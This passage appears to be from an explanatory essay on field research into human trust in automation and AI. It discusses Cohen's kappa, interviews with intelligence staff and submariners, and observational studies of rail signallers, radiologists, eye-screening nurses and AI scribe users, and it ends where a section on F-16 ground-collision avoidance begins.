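Labelling a passage with a factor such as "Raw Data Inspection" is called coding. Two people may reasonably code the same passage differently, and inter-rater agreement is the extent to which they choose the same codes when working independently. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this can make the coding look more reliable than it is, because two people who assigned codes at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this chance agreement.

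Here is an invented example. Two coders read accounts of 30 incidents and decide whether "Raw Data Inspection" is present in each.

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: present** | 15 | 3 |
| **Coder A: absent** | 3 | 9 |

They agree on 24 of the 30 incidents, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder marks the factor as present in 18 incidents, or 60 percent. If they had marked incidents at random at that rate, both would have said "present" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and "absent" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.52. Kappa is the improvement on chance that the coders achieved, divided by the largest improvement possible:

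kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.58 is moderate agreement, though the cut-offs are arbitrary.

Kappa can be much lower for a rare code. Suppose the coders again agree on 24 incidents and disagree on six, split three and three, but now they agree that the factor is present in only one incident and absent in 23. Observed agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement rises to about 0.77 because two people who almost always say "absent" will usually agree. Kappa therefore falls to about 0.13. A list like ELATE, with 53 items from 67 cases, is likely to contain many rare codes, and their kappas would depend heavily on one or two decisions.

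Some qualitative researchers object to agreement statistics such as kappa for a more basic reason. Brown and colleagues distinguish realist and constructivist views of what interviews can reveal. Most users of the critical decision method have been realists, who think that expert reasoning has a structure that interviews can partly uncover. Constructivists put more emphasis on how knowledge depends on context and on the knower's experience. If the researcher's own experience also shapes what an interview means, then two good readers may interpret it differently, and a high kappa may show only that they had the same training. In reflexive thematic analysis, which Power and Alison used for part of their study, coding is openly interpretive, and the approach's developers think agreement scores don't belong in it.

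Researchers who want a high kappa may also choose shallow codes. Two coders can easily agree that a participant mentioned a software update, but they will find it harder to agree that the participant felt betrayed by it, which may be the more important observation.

Many teams therefore settle their codes by discussion. In Islam and colleagues' study, three researchers identified concepts separately and then merged them over a series of meetings. They argue that this is rigorous and makes the analysis richer, partly because people from different disciplines notice different things. Wang and colleagues likewise refined one author's first draft into a final set of 39 codes.

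Defenders of kappa can reply that discussion may hide disagreement. A junior researcher may give way to a senior one, and readers will see only the consensus. A kappa calculated before the discussion shows how much disagreement the coders had to resolve, and a low value may mean that a code is vaguely defined. This use of kappa requires only that someone else be able to apply the code as intended, not that the interview have a single true reading. Researchers can also combine the two methods by coding independently, calculating agreement, and then discussing the differences. Dorton and Harper took this approach, with independent coding and adjudication, in their earlier research on intelligence work.

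The reply is most convincing when researchers count things. The fireground study's percentages, for example, depend on whether other coders would classify the decision points the same way. For ELATE, Dorton and Stanley coded by discussion and did not calculate an agreement statistic. They defend this by saying that they claim only that each item applies to at least one incident, and make no claim about how common or important the items are. That is a reasonable defence of the list as a set of prompts, but it would not justify a developer ranking the 53 items by the number of incidents behind each.

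## What have interviews with intelligence staff and submariners found?

A trust factor is a feature of the system, the person or the setting that is said to raise or lower trust. ELATE cannot show which trust factors come up most often, but the research that supplied many of its examples counted them. In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) asked US intelligence professionals about incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI system, and looked for trust factors in their answers.

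The study covers the 30 incidents from 29 people mentioned earlier. Dorton and Harper looked for people who had planned, collected or analysed intelligence, or had used it to make military decisions. The participants came from several intelligence disciplines and had worked for many organisations in the US military and intelligence community. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the tools discussed mostly detect, classify, search or estimate.

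The research team took its factors from earlier literature and marked each one as present or absent in each story. They would mark explainability as present, for example, both when a clear explanation won someone's trust and when a missing explanation lost it. The counts therefore show how often a factor came up, but not how much it raised or lowered trust. The most prominent factors were explainability and the AI's performance, and most incidents involved at least two factors.

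### Explainability and performance

Explainability may matter so much to analysts partly because they have to justify their conclusions to other people. In their 2021 article, Dorton and Harper imagine an analyst who is asked how they reached a finding and answers only ".79". A commander would probably not base a high-stakes decision on that answer, and Dorton and Harper see no reason to accept it from software.

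An explanation also gives users something to check. One participant's tool showed which words and phrases had led it to flag a text. Dorton and Stanley quote the participant as saying that this "reinforced that it was capturing the right things".

Some of the explanations that users lacked had little to do with algorithms. One tool produced a map with areas in red, yellow and green. Its users believed the map was correct, but realised they did not know whether red meant that they should never go there or just that they should be more alert. Another system watched for something rare and gave no output until it found it, so its users thought it was broken. Users needed a better key for the map and a sign that the detector was working, which an account of the model's inner workings would not have provided.

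These users also judged performance differently than a developer might. Some came to trust a tool with poor accuracy because they cared most about recall, the share of real threats that a tool finds. Suppose that ten reports out of 100,000 describe real threats, and a tool flags 200 reports, including nine of the ten. Its recall is 90 percent, but its precision, the share of flagged reports that describe real threats, is only 4.5 percent. The tool is still useful because an analyst can read 200 reports but not 100,000. One participant in a similar position said, "I had nothing to lose by using the tool." That slightly overstates the case, since people who use the tool may assume it has found every threat.

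Another participant gained confidence in an algorithm because its results were consistently imperfect, which made it possible to test whether it was working properly. Users lost trust in a predictive tool that did well when it had enough data, because real operations could never supply enough. The programme was cancelled, even though one participant called its models the best of their kind ever built.

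### Nine naval stories

The 2021 article reports early results from the same project, so it is not independent support for the later paper, but it does give counts. Dorton and Harper had nine stories about naval intelligence at that point, mostly from people who had worked close to operations. In four, the participant gained trust, and in five, the participant lost it. The team checked for about a dozen factors, including these:

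| Factor | Trust gained (4 stories) | Trust lost (5 stories) | Total (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability, explainability or feedback | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Usefulness | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Errors or false alarms | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Reputation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the losses, a ship's captain did not understand how a geospatial tool arrived at its navigation advice, so the captain could not tell whether overriding the advice was safe. In another, bad data caused a tool to give search and rescue planners bad results, and the planners did not know enough about how the tool worked to find the errors.

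Participants who gained trust said that understanding the algorithms helped even when the output was wrong, because they knew why it was wrong. One signals intelligence collector found that a system was good at alerting people to a signal but weak at classifying it. The collector used it for alerts, made allowances for its classifications, and was happy with it overall. The collector had developed calibrated trust in a single function, which the carrier's watchstander had too little information to do.

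The factors overlap a great deal. Understandability came up in eight of the nine stories and usefulness in six, so at least five involved both. All three stories of lost trust that involved errors or false alarms also involved a lack of understanding, so they cannot show whether someone who understood the errors would still have lost trust in the system. The accounts of gained trust suggest that such a person might not have.

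One reason to be cautious about understandability ranking first is that the interview questions may have prompted it. If the naval participants heard the questions in the ELATE guide about why the AI acted as it did and what they wished they had known, most of them would have talked about understanding whether or not it was on their minds. The guide has no similar question about reputation or security.

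The other reason is how the team divided up the factors. It gave understanding, explanation and feedback a single code, but gave errors, reliability and predictability one each, even though those last three all concern how well a system works. A different division could change the order. Performance is one of the two leading factors in the 2022 paper, but the 2021 list has no factor of that name.

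The zero for predictability is surprising because researchers in the pasteurisation plant experiments treated predictability as one of the foundations of trust. One participant's comment may explain it. The tools take in data and make estimates, the participant said, and "the nature of submarine warfare is dealing with ambiguous information". A pump operator can reasonably expect the pump to match the flow of incoming milk every time, but an analyst does not expect that consistency from a tool that interprets faint and incomplete signals from an enemy who is trying to hide. The same attitude may explain why nobody gained trust from an absence of errors, though Dorton and Harper also suggest that people may experience a tool with few errors as useful or reliable.

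But nine stories are too few to rule out predictability as a factor. Even if it played a part in a quarter of all such incidents, a random sample of nine would miss it about one time in 13. The result also depends on where one factor ends and another begins, since the participant who valued consistently imperfect results was praising something very close to predictability.

Interviewees mentioned reputation only when describing how they gained trust. One analyst who joined a team already using a tool trusted it a little before trying it, because they trusted the team. Intelligence work depends heavily on trust between colleagues, so a colleague's recommendation can have a strong influence.

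### Trust that depends on other people

Researchers usually describe trust in AI as a relationship between a user and a system, with the environment in the background. Dorton calls this the dyadic, or two-party, view. When he went back to the 30 incidents, he found that people outside the pair also affected the user's trust through the way they built, fed or used the system. He calls these interactions "supradyadic". They include more than endorsement or reputation, which the usual models already cover.

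Dorton identified 27 of these interactions. Seventeen took place before the participant used the system, seven during use and three afterwards.

| When | What affected the user's trust | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Whether users or domain experts took part in development | 10 |
| Before use | How people labelled or selected the data | 7 |
| During use | Whether people who were not using the AI confirmed its output | 4 |
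| During use | Whether colleagues knew enough to notice errors | 2 |
| During use | Whether someone could provide technical support | 1 |
| After use | How colleagues used or misused the output | 2 |
| After use | Whether users could send feedback to the developers | 1 |

In one of the interactions before use, analysts labelled data to train a model. The analysts varied in skill, and the process did not let them say "I don't know" or record how confident they were. A participant who knew this lost trust in the resulting system. Knowing how people built a system could also raise trust. Another participant trusted a system more because its developers had changed their usual practice and were working with industry and younger users.

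While using an AI, one participant asked another intelligence cell about a threat the AI had identified, and the cell confirmed that the threat was in the area. Dorton reasons that trust would fall if colleagues contradicted the AI, but he has no example of this. In the closest case, outside analysts reported that an output must be wrong, but it turned out to be right.

Two other participants lost trust in the AI because their colleagues had come to depend on it and no longer learned or kept up the knowledge they needed to spot its mistakes. The AI itself may have been as accurate as before.

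In the example from after use, newer users of a tool suitable only for quick estimates passed its figures to their superiors as fact. The participant's team needed a month or more to work out the real answer, which differed from the figure everyone had accepted. The team then had to tell colleagues to go back to their bosses and say they had been wrong.

The same account can count toward more than one of these figures, so they do not represent 27 separate incidents out of 30. One account, for example, includes both a complaint about developers who did not understand what users needed and the story about quick estimates. Dorton also did much of this analysis alone, and a second reader might well have drawn the boundaries differently. By contrast, he and Harper had coded the trust factors independently and measured their agreement.

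Dorton himself acknowledges a more serious doubt, which is that the effect on trust may not be supradyadic when people feed bad data into a system. Users may simply expect the bad data to make the system perform poorly, and performance is already a standard factor in dyadic models. If so, all seven interactions about data could turn out not to be supradyadic. The same could be true of some of the ten about development, because a user who complains that developers ignored the users may be explaining why the tool turned out to be useless.

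In the story about quick estimates, the participant seems to have lost trust in colleagues while trusting the AI as much as before. In the longer quotation that Dorton and Stanley give, the participant says, "I lost trust in [other] people's use of the tool," and also claims to understand what the tool is for. Recording this as lost trust in the AI hides the distinction. Dorton allows that some of his cases may not concern trust and that "fitness", or how suitable a system is for its work, could be a better word for them.

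The cases still help explain why people stop using a system. A developer told only that users have lost trust may try to improve the model, when the remedy is to stop new staff from presenting rough estimates as facts.

### Dorton's two expressions for trust

Dorton writes the dyadic and supradyadic views as two mathematical expressions. In slightly simplified notation, the dyadic one is:

T ~ f(v₁, v₂, …, vₘ)

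T is a user's trust in an AI system in a particular environment. Each v is the level of one trust factor, such as explainability or usefulness, and m is the number of factors present. The expression states that trust depends in some way on all of them. The supradyadic version adds further terms:

T ~ f(v₁, v₂, …, vₘ, h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

Each h is the level of one interaction that other people have with the system, and n is the number of these interactions. For the participant who checked a threat with another intelligence cell, the first expression allows the cell's answer to affect trust only through an existing factor, such as how well the AI seems to perform. The second expression has a separate term for the answer.

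Neither expression can be tested as a model, because almost any set of results would fit both. The letter f stands for any function, so the expressions do not specify whether a term raises or lowers trust, how strongly it does so, or whether it matters more in combination with another. They have no scale for measuring the terms, no fixed list of factors, and no term for time, although trust can fall after an incident and sometimes recovers by itself. Dorton offers the second expression as a "folk theory" and thinks even this version is probably a gross oversimplification.

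Researchers could test a narrower claim by giving two groups of analysts the same tool with the same outputs, and telling only one group that inexperienced staff had labelled the training data. If that group trusted the tool less, knowledge about other people would have affected trust. To address Dorton's own objection, the researchers would also need to show both groups the tool's record of right and wrong answers. Otherwise the group told about the labelling might simply expect more errors, and its lower trust would reflect the tool's expected performance.

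In *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024), Hoffman questions listing factors in order to design trust into a system. He would rather study trusting, a process that emerges and keeps changing as people work with a machine, than trust as a fixed attitude. If he is right, adding more terms to Dorton's expression will not help much, because their levels and importance would change during the work. The critical incident interviews partly support him, since many of the people interviewed changed their minds. But designers have to decide what to build before people start working with the machine, and a list of factors at least gives them somewhere to start.

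### Submariners and systemic trust

Dorton and colleagues extended the argument about other people in *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a study with submariners that appeared online in August 2025 and in print in July 2026. Systemic trust is the idea that the people, technology and work that make up a sociotechnical system, and the interactions among them, all affect trust in the AI within it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the study as a case study of what researchers can learn by looking at trust across the whole system.

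Supradyadic trust involves other people as well as the user and the machine. Systemic trust also involves the other equipment and the work. In the carrier incident, a supradyadic account could include whoever chose the worst-case setting without making sure the watchstanders knew about it. A systemic account could also include the display that gave no reason for the label, the supervisor's absence, and the ship's qualifications off Virginia, where the label made little sense. It could then cover how the false alarm affected the way the section later worked with the software.

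This breadth makes the theory useful as a reminder of where to look for influences on trust, but hard to refute, because no observation can count against the claim that anything in a workplace may affect trust. The theory would be more informative if it predicted, for example, that changing a submarine's watch routine would alter the crew's trust in an unchanged AI system, and roughly how large that effect would be compared with the effect of a better display.

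Other researchers have also called for trust to be studied more broadly. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on research needs, criticises the lack of research on how organisational and social factors shape trust in AI. It also objects to definitions that confine trust to whether people rely on a system or comply with it in a risky situation. In a paper for NATO, Barrett-Taylor and Byrne of the Alan Turing Institute argue that military AI is a collection of technologies and relationships rather than a single actor, and that everyone from commanders to logisticians may have to reconsider what trusting it means. These arguments support studying the whole system, but they do not show that systemic trust describes it correctly.

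Megan Field's British study (2019), a conference paper also titled *Trust in Automation*, used interviews and focus groups with 27 people. Seven were civilians and 20 were military, including nine from the submarine service. The military participants had served for seven to 36 years. Field asked general questions, such as what participants thought of automation and how they would describe trust, instead of asking them to describe one incident.

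Many participants felt that automation restricted their independence, especially when it took over or shared a teammate's tasks. This was most noticeable among the submariners. Participants disagreed about whether military life made people more ready to adapt to new technology. Some thought their training and command responsibilities prepared them to trust it, while others thought bad experiences and a wish to stay in control held them back.

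Field also noticed that people often described trust by recounting something that had gone wrong, although researchers tend to define trust as a positive expectation. Critical incident interviews already tend to favour dramatic events, and this habit could strengthen that tendency.

One participant quoted in Field's conference slides said that people instinctively trust their teammates even though "they fall asleep, they miss things", while automation is entirely logical. Another found it easier to forgive a machine than a person, because a machine could not have made the mistake on purpose. Together with the account of the analyst who trusted a tool because the team did, these quotations suggest that close bonds within a team may increase trust in a tool that trusted colleagues already use, but reduce trust in one that seems to be taking a colleague's place.

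The British findings about submariners should be interpreted with care. Before the interviews, Field had described submarine life as distinctive because crews are isolated for long periods and greatly value trust and kinship between people. That expectation may have influenced what seemed important in the transcripts. Submariners also made up nearly half of the military group, and Field reports that they expressed their attitudes more clearly and confidently than the others. Someone who speaks more confidently about independence does not necessarily value it more, and the study did not observe whether submariners used automation differently from soldiers or pilots.

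## What does watching people at work add to asking them?

Field's submariners described what they thought of automation, but nobody watched them use it. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched British railway signallers work alongside an automated system, then asked them how much they trusted it. This combination is still unusual. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them mainly through self-reports.

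### The signalling study

A signaller at a computer workstation controls the trains in one area of track. Automated Route Setting (ARS) does most of the routine work, setting each train's route from the timetable and deciding which train should go first when some are late. By the time of the study, ARS had been running on parts of the UK network for several decades, so the findings concern older automation rather than modern machine learning.

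ARS does not show which route it will set next. Signallers learn from experience when it is likely to choose badly, and they step in beforehand by setting the route themselves or stopping ARS from working on one section of track. They can also switch it off, but rarely do except in severe disruption. Signallers can therefore rely on ARS to varying degrees, unlike participants in the many experiments where people only kept or changed an answer.

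Balfe and colleagues chose two workstations in each of four signalling centres, using a checklist of features such as signals and level crossings to find ones that made similar demands. A researcher observed each workstation three times, always from 4:30 to 6:00 p.m. and under the same timetable, so the signallers observed at a given workstation dealt with almost the same trains. Fieldwork rarely allows more control than this. The 24 observations covered 21 signallers, because three happened to be on duty twice. All were men who had used ARS for at least five years.

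The researcher used structured observation, in which the observer sorts behaviour into categories chosen beforehand, and recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds.

| Activity | What counted | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watching the screens and doing nothing else | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time | Anything unrelated to current signalling, such as chatting, reading or making tea | 22% | 4–66% |
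| Planning | Looking up timetables or delays | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervention | Using the trackerball or keyboard to direct or query ARS | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communication | Calls and conversations about current signalling | 8% | 0.4–21% |

Signallers at one centre also spent some time on camera screens for level crossings.

For some of these codes, the researcher had to judge from posture how closely a signaller was watching. In a pilot study, the team could distinguish five levels of monitoring. At the highest, the signaller sat up and stared at one spot with a hand on the trackerball, waiting for the right moment to intervene. At the lowest, he leaned back with his hands behind his head, and the researcher could not tell whether he was looking at the screens. The researchers could not reliably record five levels every five seconds, so they kept two, active monitoring for sitting up and passive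 monitoring for sitting back. After training, a second researcher agreed with the first on 80 percent of codes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65.

### What the signallers did

Signallers at the same workstation behaved very differently. At one in the second centre, quiet time averaged 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across only three observations. Balfe and colleagues conclude that monitoring and intervention depend more on the person than on the workstation.

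Repeat observations of three signallers complicate that conclusion. One behaved almost identically both times. Another behaved differently, but one of his days was disrupted. The third worked at the same workstation on two days when operations reportedly ran smoothly, yet he intervened far more on one of them, and Balfe and colleagues could not explain why. If one signaller can vary that much, some of the apparent difference between signallers must come from differences between days, and ninety minutes may be too short to establish who intervenes often.

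The observations also revealed habits that signallers might not have thought to mention. Spells of active monitoring averaged 13 seconds and often fell between interventions, while spells of passive monitoring lasted about twice as long and tended to coincide with quiet time. Signallers seemed to monitor less when they had someone to talk to, but none left his workstation for three minutes or more. A signaller could truthfully say in an interview that he keeps an eye on ARS, but he could hardly give these figures.

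### Trust and intervention

After the observation, each signaller rated his agreement with 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. The average answer to "I trust ARS" was neutral, and three signallers strongly disagreed. All the signallers agreed that ARS performed well in normal conditions, but they rated it very poorly in disrupted ones. Most considered it less competent than themselves. Even so, only one chose to work without it while the researcher was there.

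To relate these answers to behaviour, Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers at each workstation with one another and sorted them into high, medium and low groups for monitoring, intervention and quiet time. They excluded two observations with significant disruption and counted each person only once, leaving 19 people. They then tested whether the high and low groups answered the questionnaire differently.

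The eight signallers who intervened least differed from the five who intervened most on seven statements about ARS. They were more likely to agree that they trusted it, could rely on it to work properly, and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They were also more likely to agree that it announced what it was going to do and coped with situations they had no reason to expect it to handle. Those who intervened most were more likely to call it very unpredictable.

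Signallers with a lot of quiet time were more likely to find ARS easy to understand, and to believe it was right when they were unsure about one of its decisions. Signallers who monitored more did not differ on any statement from those who monitored less, although the team had expected people with less trust to monitor more.

Balfe and colleagues write that lower trust results in more intervention. That fits the laboratory research, but frequent intervention could also cause low trust. A signaller who keeps stepping in has fewer chances to see what ARS would have done, so he may never come to understand or trust it. He also filled in the questionnaire just after spending 90 minutes repeatedly correcting ARS.

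Balfe and colleagues treat signallers' interventions as disuse of the automation, but they did not assess whether the interventions made the trains run better. A signaller who steps in just before ARS would delay a train may have better calibrated trust than a colleague who lets the delay happen.

### How strong is the evidence?

Each observation produced 1,080 codes, or almost 26,000 in total. More codes give a more precise picture of each signaller's 90 minutes, but he still counts only once in the comparison about trust, and no test involved more than 14 people.

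The number of tests also matters. If Balfe and colleagues tested all 19 statements against all three activities, they ran 57 tests. At the usual threshold, one test in 20 shows a difference when none exists, so they could expect about three differences by chance, and they found nine. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce nine or more only about once in 500 such studies.

But the tests are not independent, since a signaller who likes ARS will probably agree with most of the favourable statements. If a few enthusiasts happened to be in the low-intervention group, several tests could pass together. One result suggests that general approval affected the answers. The low-intervention group was more inclined to agree that "ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions", even though ARS does not indicate which route it will set.

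None of the nine differences is convincing by itself. The clearest difference, on the statement "I understand how ARS works", has a p-value of about 0.016, but a strict correction for 57 tests would require a value below 0.0009. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that signallers who intervened less had a better opinion of ARS, but weak evidence about which parts of that opinion mattered.

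### Why understanding and not competence?

*Understanding Is Key* reports that responses to two of the three statements about understanding differed between the intervention groups, and responses to the third differed between the quiet-time groups. Responses to the three statements about competence did not differ between any of the groups, although competence had been the main influence on trust in Muir and Moray's experiments. Balfe and colleagues suggest that trust in real automation may be fundamentally different from trust in laboratory automation, perhaps because rigorous training makes operators so competent themselves that the automation's competence matters less.

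A simpler explanation is that the signallers had all used the same system for years and largely agreed about its competence. If everyone gives the same answer to a statement about competence, the answers cannot distinguish two groups, even if competence matters a great deal. Laboratory experimenters, by contrast, varied competence by adding errors. If one signalling centre had used a much worse version of ARS, its signallers might well have trusted it less and intervened more.

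The experiments therefore address what happens to trust when automation gets worse, while the signalling study addresses why some people rely more than others on the same automation. Understanding is a plausible explanation for that difference in reliance. But the signallers rated their own understanding and nobody tested it, so some of them may have been confident and wrong.

Recent fieldwork in air traffic control suggests that understanding a tool helps controllers decide when to withhold trust as well as when to give it. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers, who rely on tools such as software that warns of conflicts between aircraft. Controllers learn from experience and from colleagues which unusual cases call for a check. When their understanding of how a tool works leads them to doubt it, they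 may compare its output with that of another tool. A controller who understands a tool well might therefore intervene more often in some situations.

Controllers adjust their trust in colleagues in a similar way. They use shortcuts and leave more unsaid with an experienced colleague whose style they know, but are more formal and state their intentions when working with someone newly qualified. Procter and Rouncefield's short paper gives no counts, so it can't show how common these practices are. It also concerns existing tools, not the AI agents that motivated the study.

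### Radiologists who all clicked the button

Balfe and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of observation records "what happens but not why". Ethnographers spend long periods with the people they study and take detailed notes, which helps them better understand the reasons for what people do but doesn't produce percentages.

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed 40 radiologists in three departments of a US teaching hospital. They observed the radiologists for more than 500 hours over ten months, starting in January 2019, and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. They also held 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work or short breaks. The radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud to trainees, so the researchers could hear much of it without asking.

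In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result. The two usually differed, and the AI's result came without an explanation. The radiologists' next step depended on the department.

Doctors looking for lung cancer investigated the areas the AI had marked by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring images, changing the contrast and checking older scans. One doctor, puzzled by three marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. When the AI failed to load for another doctor, she messaged a technician, then phoned, and reluctantly finished her report without it.

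Breast radiologists tended to glance at the marked area and move on. "I blow so many things off," one said. Each radiologist typically assessed more than 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes per patient.

The third department estimated the maturity of children's bones from an X-ray of the hand. When the AI disagreed, its radiologists looked again at the same X-ray and textbook, and rarely changed their minds. The AI gave ages in years and months, but their reference images were a year apart, so they could not work out how it had reached such a precise answer.

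Observation showed what people did with a result they could not explain, including the checks that allowed lung radiologists to use an opaque tool without simply deferring to it. A record of clicks would have shown everyone using the AI. Questions about general attitudes would not have revealed the difference between departments, since all three were positive about adopting new technology. Interviews about each tool would have revealed part of it, because lung radiologists praised theirs and breast radiologists complained.

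The study cannot establish why only one department made those checks, because the departments differed in several ways at once. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that differences in time pressure, the richness of the images and the AI's ability to reduce uncertainty all played a part. For example, a CT scan offers many more ways to examine a suspicious spot than a single X-ray does. But the departments also dealt with different diseases and used different tools.

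The researchers also did not know which diagnoses were correct. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of an area that the AI had not marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged the area benign. The AI may have been right, but nobody had the long-term results to confirm it. The breast radiologists' habit of dismissing the AI could therefore have been either disuse or good calibration.

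### Eye screening in Thailand

Fieldwork can also reveal that something other than trust is the main obstacle to using an AI system. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage. The team regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months, watching nurses screen patients and interviewing them (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

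Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *MIT Technology Review* (2020) reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of their images because they were not clear enough. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes thought a rejected image looked healthy, and spent time retaking or editing it. They also had to send the images over slow internet connections. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours while others had been waiting since six in the morning.

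The system may still have been good at detecting disease. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of such screening in Thailand with 7,651 patients, found an accuracy of 94.7 percent for disease that threatened patients' sight. But that figure doesn't cover how long patients waited or what nurses did with rejected images. A nurse could trust the system's diagnoses completely and still be unable to rely on it when it didn't give one.

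The team changed the trial because of what they had seen. Eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, so the clinic no longer automatically referred every patient whose image was rejected.

Asking was useful too. Nurses said they hoped the AI would help them prove their own readings to doctors. "They don't believe us," one explained. Someone who only watched might have seen a nurse show a doctor a result without realising why. Beede worked for Google, which had an interest in the system's success, but the team still published findings that the system caused trouble in clinics.

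### Fieldwork in 2025 and 2026

Much recent fieldwork in healthcare concerns ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and use a language model to draft the notes. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, studied a 2025 pilot in the English National Health Service. They collected interview data from 45 people and observed 16 hours of consultations at two primary care and two hospital sites. Clinicians generally stopped typing while the scribe was on, then checked and corrected its draft. Their interaction with patients often improved, but they had to adjust how they spoke so that the software would capture their reasoning.

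Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area in autumn 2024. Two researchers shadowed five of them for up to four hours each, using a form that covered speech, gestures, where the doctor looked, and data entry after the appointment. The other 12 were unable or unwilling to have observers, so they demonstrated their AI scribes over a video call. All 17 described dealing with transcription errors, and 14 said the scribes left out things nobody had said aloud, such as a pointing gesture.

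*A quality of mercy is not trained* (2025) draws on a longer period of observation. It examines the development of an AI tool for scheduling operations at a Canadian hospital. The researchers shadowed scheduling clerks and attended meetings where clinicians, managers and developers designed the tool, which let them compare how people in the meetings imagined scheduling with how the clerks did it.

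| Study | Work observed | Watching | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balfe and colleagues | Rail signalling | 36 hours | 21 questionnaires |
| Lebovitz and colleagues | Medical imaging | Over 500 hours | 33 interviews |
| *A quality of mercy is not trained* | Scheduling of operations | 82 hours with clerks, 27.5 hours in meetings | 56 interviews |
| Cresswell and colleagues | Medical consultations | 16 hours | 45 people interviewed |
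| Huang and colleagues | Medical consultations | At most 20 hours | 17 interviews |

The two scribe studies rely mainly on interviews, with some observation. Huang and colleagues say their findings come predominantly from interviews, and that they used the observations to prepare questions and support themes. A few hours of watching works well for those purposes, but it cannot show how often doctors miss an error in a draft.

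Researchers also still use structured observation, often to time work. In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* (2026), a Danish study of fracture-detection software, a researcher followed a trauma nurse and timed each stage of 52 emergency visits to see whether the timings supported what clinicians had said in a survey. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026) is a time-and-motion study, partly prompted by wide differences in the time savings organisations had reported. Timings can test a claim that a tool saves work, but someone may save time by trusting the tool too much.

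### How being watched changes behaviour

People may behave differently when they know someone is studying them. Researchers often call this the Hawthorne effect, after studies at an Illinois factory in the 1920s and 1930s. A signaller might monitor ARS more closely to look diligent, or leave it alone because he thinks his managers want him to use it.

The signalling researcher asked each man to act as if she were not there. Some talked to her anyway, and she coded those conversations as quiet time. Her presence may therefore have increased the quiet time she measured, especially among sociable signallers. But one signaller spent 66 percent of his session on quiet time with a researcher taking notes beside him, which gives little sign that he was trying to make a good impression.

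If being watched affects everyone equally, it will distort the averages but not the comparison between people. It will distort the comparison too if people with little trust in a system react to being watched differently from those with more. For example, signallers who disliked ARS might have hidden their dislike by intervening less than usual, which would make the link between trust and intervention look weaker than it is.

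One remedy is to stay long enough for people to get used to the observer. A radiologist with 100 patients a day would find it hard to keep up an act for ten months. Still, the radiologists who reasoned aloud for trainees had an audience even without the observer, and may have been more thorough than when they worked alone.

Some fieldworkers take a job in the workplace they study. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two doctoral students trained as junior analysts in a security operations centre, where staff investigate possible cyberattacks. They worked regular shifts and handled the same tickets as everyone else, and their colleagues came to see them as part of the team. People are probably less guarded with a colleague than with a visitor. But the project also used the students' notes to design an AI companion for the centre, and analysts might be reluctant to criticise something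 their teammates had helped create.

People can speak and act differently around someone they know is an AI researcher. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, studied an AI system for planning radiation treatment. Many of the cancer specialists feared that AI would sideline or replace them, and at first saw the researchers as its representatives. The specialists accepted the team only after it had spent months helping with AI projects without expecting anything in return. Observations from the first week might have reflected suspicion of the researchers as much as distrust of the AI. The team later added a feature in response to users' concerns, so what they observed afterward was partly a result of their own changes.

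Researchers can also ask whether what they saw was normal. In interviews after shadowing, Huang and colleagues asked doctors to explain particular edits to the notes, and whether what they had said aloud reflected their usual practice. The second question was especially useful because doctors already adapted their speech to the scribe. The answers depend on doctors knowing their own habits, so usage logs from days without an observer would be a useful check.

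Researchers cannot observe some behaviour for ethical reasons. In Toronto, they left the room if a patient did not consent to their presence or if the doctor decided not to use the scribe. A doctor who leaves the scribe off is choosing not to rely on it, so the researchers missed some of the decisions most relevant to trust. They did not shadow 12 of the doctors, and instead asked them about pausing the scribe.

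## How does trust change over months and years?

Fieldworkers who stay for months usually describe how people used a system over the whole period rather than how their trust in it changed. Researchers working with the US Air Force did track that change, questioning F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) between 2012 and 2018. They started with test pilots before the system entered service and continued with operational pilots afterwards.

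### A system that takes the controls

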